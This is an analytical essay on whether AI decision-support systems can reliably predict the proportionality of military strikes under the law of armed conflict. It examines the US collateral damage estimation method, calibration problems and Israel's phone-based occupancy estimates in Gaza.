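# Can AI Decision-Support Systems Reliably Predict the Proportionality of a Particular Strike?

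## What a proportionality judgement asks, and which parts software can predict

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives people information or recommendations for a decision they still make themselves. Armed forces use such systems to help choose and assess targets, for example by identifying vehicles in drone footage, estimating how many people are in a building, or forecasting what a bomb would do to the surrounding block. The law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law) is the same with or without the software. Before an attack, a commander must decide whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. That decision depends partly on facts, which a computer may predict well or badly, and partly on a value judgement.

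### The rules

The main written source is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty on wars between states that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, the parties must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities.

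Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A house can meet that test while a militia directs its fighters from it, and fail it days later once the militia has left for good. In case of doubt, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian (Article 50) and must presume that a house, a school or a place of worship is not in military use (Article 52).

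Proportionality matters once the target is lawful. Even then, Article 51 prohibits an attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian death, injury or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Civilian deaths therefore do not by themselves make an attack unlawful.

Article 57 adds precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that poses the least danger to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. That last duty is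 especially important for forecasts, because an estimate may be out of date within minutes.

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified Protocol I, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in December 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. These states still have obligations under customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), Schmitt and Schauss, both then lawyers at the US Naval War College, note that the United States generally accepts the relevant articles as a statement of custom, with exceptions. The 2016 edition of the Pentagon's law of war manual rejected the customary status of the presumptions that protect people and objects in cases of doubt. A July 2023 revision requires decision-makers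 to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

### What the commander could have known

The proportionality rule concerns harm "expected" and advantage "anticipated", so the outcome of an attack does not settle whether it was lawful. The usual test comes from *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), in which the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted a Bosnian Serb general over the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have foreseen excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers usually call this the "reasonable commander" standard.

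One of the shellings in that case hit a football tournament in the suburb of Dobrinja. Half the victims were soldiers, but the judges still found the attack disproportionate because the harm its planners must have expected was clearly excessive. The standard can also work in an attacker's favour. When Germany ratified the Protocol, it declared that nobody should judge a commander with hindsight. A report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on a 2016 expert meeting lists a dozen states with declarations about judging decisions on the information available at the time.

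"Reasonable use" is the part that matters most for software. A commander can be excused for not knowing facts that nobody could have discovered, but not for ignoring available evidence or, under Article 57, for failing to look for it. So whether it is reasonable to act on a computer's estimate must depend, at least in part, on what the commander knows about how often such estimates have been right.

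### Where the software comes in

In planned targeting (militaries often call it "deliberate"), staff work on a target for days or weeks. Analysts build a file, other analysts vet it, weapons specialists compare munitions, and a lawyer reads the result. In dynamic targeting, nobody planned the target in advance, and a small team may have minutes. The legal duties are the same, but less is feasible in the time available. Schmitt and Schauss cite ICRC guidance under which the tolerable amount of doubt depends on the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would do. Time pressure makes a tool that answers in seconds more attractive, but it also removes the people who might catch the tool's errors. In planned targeting, there is more time for checks, but the file can go out of date.

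In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025), a lawyer at Utrecht University, describes six phases of the targeting cycle: setting the commander's objectives, developing and prioritising targets, analysing capabilities, assigning forces, executing the mission, and assessing the result. Dorsey finds that decision-support tools are used mainly in target development, capabilities analysis and mission execution. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) sort these tools by whether they describe (flag a vehicle in an image), predict (forecast where enemy troops will move) or recommend (propose an action). Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human input and are used only in the execution phase, although Blanchard and Bruun accept that the distinction between them and decision-support tools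 can be unclear in practice.

The early phases of targeting deserve more attention than they usually get. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) draws on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023 to argue that software now helps identify, select and nominate targets. If a system has already put a building on the target list, a later estimate of civilian harm starts from the assumption that the building belongs there, so even a very good estimate of the blast will not reveal that the target was wrong.

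### Six questions inside one judgement

A commander's decision combines several questions, and they differ in whether anyone could later check the answer.

| Question | Kind of answer | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| What or who is the target? | Fact, under a legal definition | Inspection, captured records, testimony |
| How many civilians are present? | Forecast | A count of who was there |
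| What will the weapon do? | Forecast | A survey of damage and casualties |
| What indirect harm will follow? | Forecast over weeks or months | Hospital, water and power records, compared with what would have happened anyway |
| What military advantage will follow? | Part forecast, part evaluation | Later events, for the effect but not for its worth |
| Would the harm be excessive? | Evaluation | Nothing that happens afterwards |

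Labelling a person a lawful target requires a legal definition as well as facts, so the choice of ground truth (the facts against which someone checks a prediction) is partly a choice of law. Schmitt and Schauss hold that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, apart from medical and religious personnel. The ICRC's guidance limits this to members with a continuous combat function. If engineers train a classifier on examples labelled "member", flagging the group's bookkeeper counts as correct, even though the bookkeeper has no combat function. A commander who follows the ICRC's guidance therefore learns little from an excellent score against those labels.

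The number of civilians present is a more clear-cut question, but the answer changes by the hour. The weapon's effect is the most physical of the six, and planners estimate it from the munition, the distance to the blast, the density of people nearby and the strength of the structure. The forecast still depends on knowing the site, because explosives or a tunnel that nobody knew about can bring down far more than the model predicted.

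Indirect harm is harder to predict than direct harm. In *Deciding under algorithms*, Geairon, an independent legal researcher, considers an electrical substation that serves both a military user and the civilian grid. Without a model, a planner knows that a blackout would hurt people but can say little about how long it would last or whom it would affect. A simulation of the grid could estimate the duration, the districts affected and the consequences for water supply and hospitals. Geairon concludes that such tools raise the level of diligence the law can expect, because they make more of the harm foreseeable. The argument relies on civilian grid models because militaries publish little about their own. Geairon also points out that wartime data miss improvised repairs and informal aid routes, so a simulation may unintentionally leave out serious harm. Lawyers also disagree about how much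 indirect harm counts. The 2016 US manual excludes "remote" harms as too difficult to predict, whereas Schmitt and Schauss would include any foreseeable indirect harm.

Military advantage mixes the two kinds of question. We can forecast whether a strike will kill a commander and whether the commander's death will disrupt an offensive, but how much the disruption is worth is not a forecast. According to the background paper for the ICRC's meeting, the usual limits are that the advantage must be substantial and relatively close, and that purely political or economic gains do not count. Many states assess the advantage for "the attack as a whole". In 1944 the Allies bombed bridges and fuel dumps in the Pas de Calais mainly to persuade the Germans that the invasion would land there. A system with data about one of those bridges but none about the deception would have produced a badly wrong estimate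 of the bridge's military value.

Schmitt and Schauss read the remaining term, "excessive", as requiring a "significant imbalance" between civilian harm and military advantage, as a reasonable attacker would see it. Harm that only slightly outweighs the advantage is not enough. Two careful officers who agree on every forecast can still disagree about whether the harm would be excessive. Some of the diplomats who negotiated the Protocol objected that the rule compares things with no common measure, and whether anyone can measure excessiveness remains in dispute.

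### How much certainty the law asks for

The Protocol doesn't define "doubt" as a percentage. Its drafters argued over the presumption of civilian status and left the meaning of the term open. Under the British manual, the presumption applies only in cases of "substantial doubt". US ground forces in Afghanistan and Iraq used a standard of "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. A 2013 US policy for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields required "near certainty", which Schmitt and Schauss regard as a policy choice rather than a legal requirement.

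Schmitt and Schauss think the search for one threshold is a mistake. On their account mere speculation is never enough, but above that floor an attacker may accept more doubt when the target is worth more. An attack is justified, as far as identification goes, when

*value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of that harm*

The probability of achieving the effect is the product of three things: the chance that the identification is right, the chance that the weapon kills or damages the target, and the strength of the link between that damage and the effect the commander wants. With invented figures of 80, 90 and 50 per cent, the result is 36 per cent, lower than any of the three. On the other side of the inequality, the probability of unintended harm is the chance of misidentification times the chance that the weapon works. Schmitt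 and Schauss offer the formulas as a way of thinking and insist that nobody should apply them mechanically, since the values have no units.

Even so, the inequality shows how an overconfident system would distort the judgement. Suppose the system gives a 90 per cent chance that the man in a building is an insurgent commander, when such identifications are right only 60 per cent of the time. The error affects both sides of the inequality, because it raises the chance of hitting the right man and lowers the chance of killing the wrong one. The attack then looks six times better than it is, since the system puts the odds at nine to one when they are really three to two.

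Other scholars want a stricter standard. Adil Haque, whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, requires at least a reasonable belief based on decisive evidence, and more certainty as the target's value falls, because he considers mistakenly killing an innocent person worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one. Geoffrey Corn proposes tiers of evidence modelled on US search-and-seizure law, with the lowest tier for obviously military targets. Schmitt and Schauss more plausibly describe what states do, but their scheme gives attackers the most latitude with high-value targets, when they are presumably also most tempted to believe a doubtful identification. Under all of these approaches, a single confidence threshold in software could not replace the legal test.

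Experts disagree about how to count uncertain harm to bystanders. Suppose a system gives a 40 per cent chance that a family of six is at home, and the weapon would kill everyone inside. The Harvard manual on air and missile warfare takes "expected" to mean more likely than not, which would leave the family out of the count. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, on cyber operations, would count harm in full if the attacker reasonably expects it and ignore it if it is speculative, so the family counts as six deaths or none. A minority would give harm less weight the less likely it is, and Schmitt and Schauss agree with them. On that view the family counts as about 2.4 deaths.

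A system should therefore report the chance of each outcome. A commander who follows the Tallinn majority could not identify the risk to the family from an output of "2.4 expected casualties", and no commander could identify it from "no civilians expected".

### Right on average, wrong about one house

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days to which she gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. Checking calibration requires a record of many similar forecasts, because a single outcome can't show whether a probability was accurate. If a system gives a 5 per cent chance that a building is occupied, and a strike kills a family there, the estimate may have been sound or far too low.

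The base rate is how common something is before anyone looks at the individual case. If one person in a thousand has a disease, and a test is right 99 per cent of the time for both the sick and the healthy, only about one in eleven people who test positive has it. The same arithmetic applies when software searches a large population for a small number of fighters.

Distribution shift occurs when people use a model in conditions that differ from those in which it was built or tested. A shop that forecasts December's ice-cream sales from July's will order too much. War causes such shifts all the time, as families flee or move in with relatives, and some result from the attacker's own operations.

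Particularised data are information about this target, place and moment, as opposed to averages for an area or a type of target. A model can be well calibrated without any. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Likewise, a model that assigns every house in a district the district's average of five residents may get the total right but underestimate how many people are in a house where a wedding is being held.

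A commander who wants to rely on a forecast therefore needs a record of how the system has done in comparable cases, some reason to think the present case is comparable, and recent information about the target. Testing beforehand can provide the record. The other two have to come from the strike at hand, and sometimes they will not exist.

### Three positions

One view is that software can forecast the factual inputs while people make the judgement. Geairon takes this view, arguing that the tools can widen what a commander foresees, provided that the process around them is transparent and open to challenge and that humans remain responsible. Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl, in a 2024 post that Dorsey cites, likewise accept software as a source of input on whether a target is lawful, but not as a replacement for human judgement. This view depends on the forecasts being good enough to help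 and on people continuing to judge for themselves after the software gives them a number.

A bolder view is that software can also recommend the verdict. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an early version for autonomous weapons, an "ethical governor" that would check whether a planned attack was lawful, including whether it was proportionate, before a robot could fire. Some military lawyers now read Article 57 as requiring an analysis without requiring that a human do it, and expect that machines may one day do it at least as well as people. Testing such a system requires a standard for correct verdicts. One possible standard is agreement with experienced commanders, but they could all make the same mistake.

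The sceptical view is that software is unfit for either job in practice. Dorsey comes close to this view, warning that the tools may reduce proportionality to arithmetic and push aside the legal and ethical reasoning that the rule requires, and that speed and scale would then multiply the harm. But Dorsey also grants that decision-support systems can help to protect civilians. Blanchard and Bruun describe a related danger, automation bias, in which people defer to a machine's output until they merely approve it. To establish that the software is unfit, a sceptic has to show that in real operations the data are too thin, the time too short or the users too deferential for the forecasts to be useful. A system whose forecasts for individual strikes matched later counts, and whose users caught its errors, would be strong evidence against this claim.

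## The US collateral damage estimate

US forces forecast civilian harm with a method that uses little or no AI. A trained analyst measures distances on an image, looks up values in tables and, if necessary, calculates a casualty estimate with a calculator. An AI tool for the same job would have to beat this method's accuracy, which the Pentagon has never published. Some of the people who have studied the issue for the Pentagon doubt that it knows how accurate the method is.

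The rules are in an instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers. Two older editions are public, both titled *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2009, 2015). The newest edition cited in public documents is 3160.01E, dated 31 July 2024. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites it and covers the same five levels of analysis as the older editions. The Joint Chiefs probably did not revise the instruction again before the syllabus came out, since the school would probably have cited the newer edition. Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands, and one run by NATO, teach from the same syllabus. The details below come from the public editions, and some may have changed since.

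### Five questions and five levels

Both public editions require staff to answer five questions before any attack. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians, protected objects or environmental hazards within range of the weapon? Could a different weapon or method of attack spare them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure? Would that harm be excessive, and must a higher commander decide?

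In a footnote to the first question, the Joint Chiefs say that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The analyst who estimates the damage only confirms that someone else has identified the target.

The analyst then works through up to five levels. The first four rely mainly on the collateral effects radius, the distance within which a weapon's risk to people or buildings exceeds a set threshold.

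| Level | What the analyst considers | Risk allowed at the edge of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One radius covering almost any conventional US weapon | Under 10% chance of serious wounds to a person standing in the open |
| 2 | Precision-guided weapons as a class | The same |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | The same |
| 4 | A particular warhead, usually set to burst underground or inside the target, and the type of building nearby | Under 1% structural damage to that building |
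| 5 | The number of likely casualties | None: the analyst estimates the harm |

If nothing that needs protection lies inside the radius, the result is "low" and the analysis can usually stop. Otherwise the result is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, where the radius is usually smaller but more restrictions apply to the attack. For example, a bomb that bursts inside a building throws fewer fragments into the street but may also do less damage to the target.

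The radius in the tables allows for inaccuracy as well as the reach of the warhead. If 90 per cent of bombs land within 6 metres of the aimpoint, and the target is within 8 metres of its recorded coordinates 90 per cent of the time, the combined error is the square root of 6² + 8², or 10 metres. The Joint Chiefs round the radii up to be cautious. Even so, "low" still includes some risk, because someone just outside a Level 3 radius could have nearly a one-in-ten chance of serious injury.

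### From floor space to a casualty estimate

Level 5 relies on a table of population densities. It lists types of building, such as middle-class houses, apartment blocks, schools, mosques and factories, with the expected number of people per 1,000 square feet by day, by night and during special events. The public copies leave the numbers blank, because each regional command fills in its own. For each building within range, the analyst calculates:

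*casualties = (floor area ÷ 1,000) × fraction affected × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor*

The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. For an ordinary building beside the target, it is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if the building only touches the outer half. The analyst adds up the casualty estimates for the buildings, includes any known human shields, and rounds up the total.

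A three-storey apartment block measuring 50 by 40 feet has 6,000 square feet of floor. If half of it is within range and the table gives four people per 1,000 square feet at night (an invented figure), the affected half holds 12 people. If the block touches only the outer half of the radius, the estimate is 3 casualties. If one corner extends into the inner half, the estimate is 12. Moving the aimpoint by a foot or two could therefore quadruple the estimate, although the danger to the residents would hardly change.

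The table gives the same figure for every apartment block of that size in the region, so it supplies only a base rate. Under the rules, the analyst should use a better figure for the specific building when current intelligence provides one, for instance because a drone crew has watched who comes and goes. The 2015 edition treats that figure as valid only while the intelligence stays current. But such intelligence is often unavailable. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting officer, told Defense Daily in 2021 that planners of the 2003 invasion of Iraq used old census figures. Garlasco was also working on a way to improve the data by aggregating phone users' locations, similar to how Israel later estimated occupancy in Gaza.

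Imagery can also be out of date. The 2009 edition limited its age to 90 days, or 180 if nothing seemed to have changed. Under the 2015 edition, an analyst without imagery from the past 90 days must present the extra risk to the commander.

The estimate gives a whole number each for day, night and special events, with no range or probability. The Joint Chiefs warn against presenting these numbers as a precise "casualty count". They require staff to tell the commander about the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate, but the worksheet has no column for them.

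### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs deliberately exclude from the estimate passers-by whose presence nobody can predict, such as drivers and pedestrians, and assume that weapons will work as designed. They also exclude secondary explosions, such as those from a hidden weapons store, because nobody can predict them consistently. Tank guns, machine guns and most aircraft cannon need no estimate.

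The estimate can also miss civilians inside the target. If a building has both civilian and military uses, the analyst counts everyone in the affected part as a civilian. If intelligence staff have classed it as purely military, the worksheet has no line for its occupants, apart from any known human shields, so the estimate would leave out a family hiding in a supposed command post.

A strike in west Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how these gaps can combine. Two snipers on the second floor of a building were threatening Iraqi troops, and a US aircraft dropped a 500-pound-class bomb on it. According to the Pentagon's investigation, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. Defense Daily reported in January 2021 that planners had skipped even an informal estimate because the threat was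 immediate and earlier observation suggested that few civilians were likely to be there. The investigating officer concluded that the general who approved the strike would have refused had he known how many people were inside. A standard estimate might not have changed his decision, since it would have excluded the explosives, and a table of normal population densities would be very unlikely to give a figure as high as 100 for the building.

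In dynamic targeting, aircrew or troops on the ground often make a "field" estimate, usually spoken. The Joint Chiefs call this a "degraded mode" with more risk. Henry, a US Army captain, points out in *The Emergence of Armed Drones and Today's Collateral Damage Problem* that the method's designers had fixed, mapped targets in mind. Henry hopes that AI could provide full estimates in real time. Speed alone would not have been enough in Mosul, where the planners also lacked information about who was inside.

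The estimate covers only some long-term harm. Level 1 includes a check for lasting damage to health or the environment, such as flooding or a release of toxic chemicals, but not for the gradual loss of homes and livelihoods over hundreds of strikes. RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, studied the 2017 battle for Raqqa in Syria. *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022) reports RAND's finding that coalition forces paid close attention to the risk in each strike but "largely ignored" the long-term effect on livelihoods. Some 60 to 80 per cent of the city became uninhabitable. Every strike in such a campaign could pass its own assessment, and nobody has to add up the harm from all of them.

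### The cut-off value

Until 2018, the casualty estimate helped determine who could approve a strike. The rules of engagement for each operation set a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If the estimate was at or below that number, the strike was "5 low" and the commander with delegated authority could approve it. If it was above, the strike was "5 high" and went to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated the decision.

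Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that the idea goes back to the first night of the Afghan war in October 2001. A drone crew had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer refused permission to fire because the four people with him might have been civilians. Months later, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan, held a conference to agree on numbers in advance.

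The limit varied widely, from 30 in Iraq in 2003 to zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. Approval from above was not always hard to get. During the war against Islamic State, Gersten sometimes telephoned General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, for permission to go as high as 15. Gersten said Austin told him every time to do as he saw best.

The cut-off could determine who should decide on a strike, but it could not determine whether the strike was proportionate, because it took no account of the military advantage.

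The Pentagon removed the cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found them "effective or useful". Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, countered that lower values had led to less civilian harm and that the numbers made distant commanders think about the people on the ground. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, thought a cut-off of zero went far beyond what the law required and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Garlasco objected that a limit on predicted deaths means little if nobody has checked the predictions. If the true toll is usually double the estimate, a cut-off of 10 predicted deaths corresponds to about 20 actual deaths. His objection seems to me the most important, because it applies to a cut-off at any level.

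Removing the term may have changed less than it seems. Former practitioners writing for Just Security explain that the authority to approve a strike still depends on levels of tolerance for civilian casualties in the rules of engagement.

### How often did these strikes harm civilians?

The most favourable figures come from *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* by Gregory McNeal, then a law professor at Pepperdine University. He reported that less than 1 per cent of pre-planned operations that followed the method caused collateral damage. Of those cases, 70 per cent resulted from misidentified targets, 22 per cent from weapon malfunctions, and 8 per cent from a conscious decision that the advantage outweighed the harm. On these figures, fewer than one operation in a thousand caused civilian harm that a commander had knowingly accepted.

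McNeal writes in *Guest Post*, a summary for the website Lawfare, that the figures cover Central Command. McNeal drew on interviews, training materials, official documents released through litigation and information requests, leaked papers and press accounts. But the summary does not give the number of operations or explain how the percentages were calculated or how a strike was determined to have harmed nobody.

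Even if the rate is right, it is weak evidence of the estimates' accuracy. Someone who predicted no civilian casualties for every strike, without examining any of them, would have been right more than 99 times in 100. The rate could be low because of careful choice of targets, strict rules, or many strikes in empty places. The rate also excludes emergency air support for troops under fire, and McNeal notes that one command in Afghanistan found such strikes on compounds more likely to harm civilians.

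The three categories of causes add up to 100 per cent, yet none obviously covers civilians whom nobody expected at a correctly identified target, as in Mosul. McNeal may have counted such cases as failures of identification. Larry Lewis, who worked on a 2010 civilian casualty study for the Joint Staff, told Defense Daily that strikes on buildings "systematically" caused casualties that nobody had anticipated when approving them.

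Later research also casts doubt on how the military counts civilian casualties. Tritten (2022), in *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes*, reports that the Pentagon counted 21 civilian casualties in Syria in 2019, while Airwars counted 490 to 1,118, at least 23 times as many. For Afghanistan that year, the Pentagon reported 108, compared with 559 in an outside count. Michael McNerney of RAND told Tritten that the Airwars procedures were "very rigorous", the military's were "flawed by comparison", and the Pentagon's estimates were "far too low".

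According to CNN's *Pentagon commits to do more to prevent civilian deaths in military operations* (2022), a 2018 review for the Joint Staff found that external sources had identified 58 per cent of the civilian casualties the Pentagon acknowledged for 2015 to 2017.

Azmat Khan and colleagues at the New York Times reached similar conclusions from the military's own files. Their investigations, which Margulies cites in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, documented repeated errors in strikes on Islamic State and basic flaws in how the military dismissed reports of civilian deaths. In August 2022 the Pentagon published a plan to reduce civilian harm, but it has since moved to close programmes created under the plan.

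This evidence does not directly refute McNeal, whose examples come from Iraq in about 2005 and Afghanistan in about 2010. Some of the gap also comes from differing definitions. Henry cites two estimates of the proportion of civilians among the victims of drone strikes in 2011: 2.5 per cent according to US officials and 35 per cent according to Columbia Law School. The estimates differ mainly because the two disagreed about who was a combatant. But a rate below 1 per cent is only as reliable as the search for victims, and the later evidence suggests that the military's searches missed many of them.

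### The argument over checking the estimates

The 2010 study for the Joint Staff called for checking the estimates against real outcomes. A 2018 follow-up that Lewis co-wrote repeated the call and stated that the process "has never been calibrated with real world data". It noted that the estimates could be too high or too low. Correcting those that were too high would give commanders more freedom to act.

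In response, the Pentagon told Defense Daily in 2021 that it already routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. It also said that statistics on how well a particular software tool reduces civilian casualties are generally impractical, because so many other things affect the outcome, including the enemy's conduct. Lewis replied that such statistics were practical and necessary, given the differences between predicted and actual harm.

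The Pentagon has a point about whether a tool reduces casualties, since researchers would have to know what would have happened without it. But they can check whether its estimates are accurate with only a list of those estimates and a reliable casualty count for each strike.

RAND examined the problem the following year in a review that Congress had ordered. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini, Sudkamp et al., 2022) argues that assessments after a strike deserve attention alongside precautions before it, because they let forces learn from experience. In a RAND commentary, *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), members of the team wrote that the Pentagon was not doing enough to learn from its failures. The Pentagon made its claim about routine updates before the RAND review, so it was not responding to the review's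 findings.

Students at the Joint Targeting School must score at least 80 per cent on a practical and a written examination. A passing score means that an analyst can apply the method correctly, but the method's tables could still be wrong.

### Testing a forecast against a poor count

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 strikes harm civilians, but the military records only 10 of them. Judged against those records, a tool that gives every strike a 1 per cent chance of harm will look perfectly calibrated, while an accurate estimate of 10 per cent will seem ten times too high. An AI system trained on those records will learn the lower figure.

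The military probably does not miss cases at random. An aircraft's camera can show a body in the street more easily than a family under a collapsed roof, and a density table is also most likely to miss hidden occupants. The same harm may therefore be missing from both the forecast and the record used to check it. Random omissions would be fairly easy to correct, because investigators could visit a sample of strike sites, work out what share of the harm the records had missed, and adjust the rest.

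Engineers can test a warhead on a range, measure the fragments and correct the estimated radius, but finding out how many people sleep in an apartment block in Mosul requires going there or speaking to people who know. Garlasco said that NATO's force in Afghanistan carried out ground investigations until 2015, and that UN staff have investigated airstrikes in hostile areas. Poor counts therefore partly result from choices about where to look. Until someone compares a fair sample of estimates with counts from investigations like these, nobody can show that an AI tool predicts civilian casualties better than the existing worksheet, or that the worksheet predicts them well.

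## Gaza: estimating how many people are in a building from phone data

During the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, the Israeli military used mobile phone data to estimate how many people were in buildings it planned to bomb. The US worksheet takes its occupancy figures from a table of typical densities for a whole region, while the Israeli method started with the number of people who lived in a particular building before the war. Software then reduced that number according to how many residents seemed to have left the neighbourhood. This is simple arithmetic and hardly counts as AI, but a far more sophisticated model would have the same limitations if it had only the same data.

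Most of what the public knows about the method comes from soldiers and officers who spoke anonymously to journalists. The main investigations are by the New York Times, which published its findings on 26 December 2024, and by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site. How often units relied on the method is in dispute. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, the Times reported that they relied on it frequently. The Israel Defense Forces, in *IDF Targeting Methods During the First Weeks of the Hamas-Israel War* (2025), referred to "an occasional reliance" on neighbourhood evacuation rates and called the published picture "partial and flawed". Human Rights Watch, in *Gaza* (2024), could not establish when and where the military used its digital tools, or what other intelligence it combined with them.

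### From an evacuation map to a number for each house

The public first learned of the phone system as a way to monitor an evacuation. On 13 October 2023 the military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. Journalists who visited its Southern Command headquarters in Beersheba saw large screens showing a map of Gaza divided into 620 blocks, each coloured by how many residents had left. The system was tracking over a million phones at the time, according to a Human Rights Watch question-and-answer document. Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha told the New York Times that it was "not a 100 percent perfect system" but gave officers the information they needed to make a decision.

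Such a map can help an army judge whether a neighbourhood has mostly emptied. Estimating who is in one house is a harder task. Two accounts describe how the military did it: Alon Sapir's legal critique, Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, and an April 2024 investigation by +972 that the website Green Social Thought republished. Together they give these steps:

1. Estimate how many people lived in the building before the war, from its size and a list of residents.
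2. Estimate how many phones are active in the block, from the signals that reach cell towers.
3. Compare that activity with the pre-war level, and treat the result as the share of residents who remain.
4. Multiply the building's pre-war occupancy by that share.

As a formula:

*people in the building = pre-war residents × (phone activity in the block now ÷ phone activity before the war)*

If half of a neighbourhood seems to have left, a house that used to have ten residents counts as a house of five. The results were not always whole numbers. The model applies one evacuation rate to everyone in a block. Before the war, the average block had about 3,700 residents, based on a population of about 2.3 million in 620 blocks.

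+972's sources said that in earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a long time verifying how many people were in a house before the air force bombed it. After October 2023, they largely left this to software because it was faster.

A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald in December 2024, describes a slightly different version. Commanders ordered one soldier's unit to estimate civilian casualties for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The analysts worked out how many people were in a district from phones connecting to a nearby tower, then divided that number by the number thought to live there. If a building's occupancy was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light, meaning the target could go to a commander for a decision. Other people told the Post that the military also used image recognition on drone footage to count civilians in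 an area, so practice probably varied between units.

### The right total and a hundred wrong houses

Suppose a block has 100 houses with 10 people in each, and half of the 1,000 residents have left. The model estimates 5 people in each house. But the 500 who stayed have gathered in 20 houses, perhaps those with the strongest walls or a working well, and the other 80 are empty.

| Houses | Estimate for each house | People in each house | Estimated total | Actual total |
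|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 crowded houses | 5 | 25 | 100 | 500 |
| 80 empty houses | 5 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Whole block | | | 500 | 500 |

The model's total for the block is correct even though its estimate for every house is wrong, because the 400 people it places in empty houses offset the 400 it leaves out of the crowded ones. If engineers tested the model by comparing its block totals with an aid agency's headcount, they would find no error.

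Even a comparison of predicted and actual deaths over many strikes might not reveal the problem. If the air force bombed ten of these houses at random and everyone inside died, the model would have predicted 50 deaths. On average, two of the ten houses would be crowded, so about 50 people would in fact die.

But air forces do not pick houses at random. The Israeli military had a tool called "Where's Daddy?" that used phone locations to alert operators when a targeted person entered a particular place, often the family home. In the example, any house with someone in it has 25 people. If the air force attacks only when its target is at home, every house it hits has five times as many people inside as estimated.

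The same error can arise without any crowding. Suppose that each family either leaves together or stays together, so that 50 houses still have all 10 residents and 50 have none. The model again estimates 5 people per house, which is half the true number in every occupied house. The underestimate for occupied houses grows as more families leave. If 80 per cent have left, the model estimates 2 people per house, but each occupied house still has 10.

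In May 2025 a strike in Khan Younis hit the home of Alaa al-Najjar, a doctor, killing nine of her ten children and fatally wounding her husband. The army said it had targeted "suspects" and that residents had evacuated the city. +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* quotes an intelligence source who said the army's tables showed the source's whole area of Khan Younis as green, meaning that 0 to 20 per cent of the population remained. The source said this was clearly wrong. +972 did not report the army's estimate for the al-Najjar house, but applying a rate of 20 per cent to a family of twelve would give 2.4 people.

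Errors of this size could change who had to approve a strike. Early in the war, mid-ranking officers could order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, according to New York Times findings summarised in Reuters' *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. The IDF denies that this was blanket permission. It says such thresholds determine which level of command must approve an attack, and that every commander must still assess proportionality. In either case, a crowded house in the example would be estimated to hold 5 people, well under the limit, when it actually held 25 and should have been over it.

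The Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t* (2026), which discusses casualty ratios for the whole war, points out that proportionality is a judgement about specific attacks. A commander therefore needs an estimate that is accurate for the building in question. A test on area totals can expose a bad model, because a model that is badly wrong about a block will usually be wrong about its houses too. But it cannot validate a prediction for one building. That requires counts from individual buildings, especially the kind that the air force attacks.

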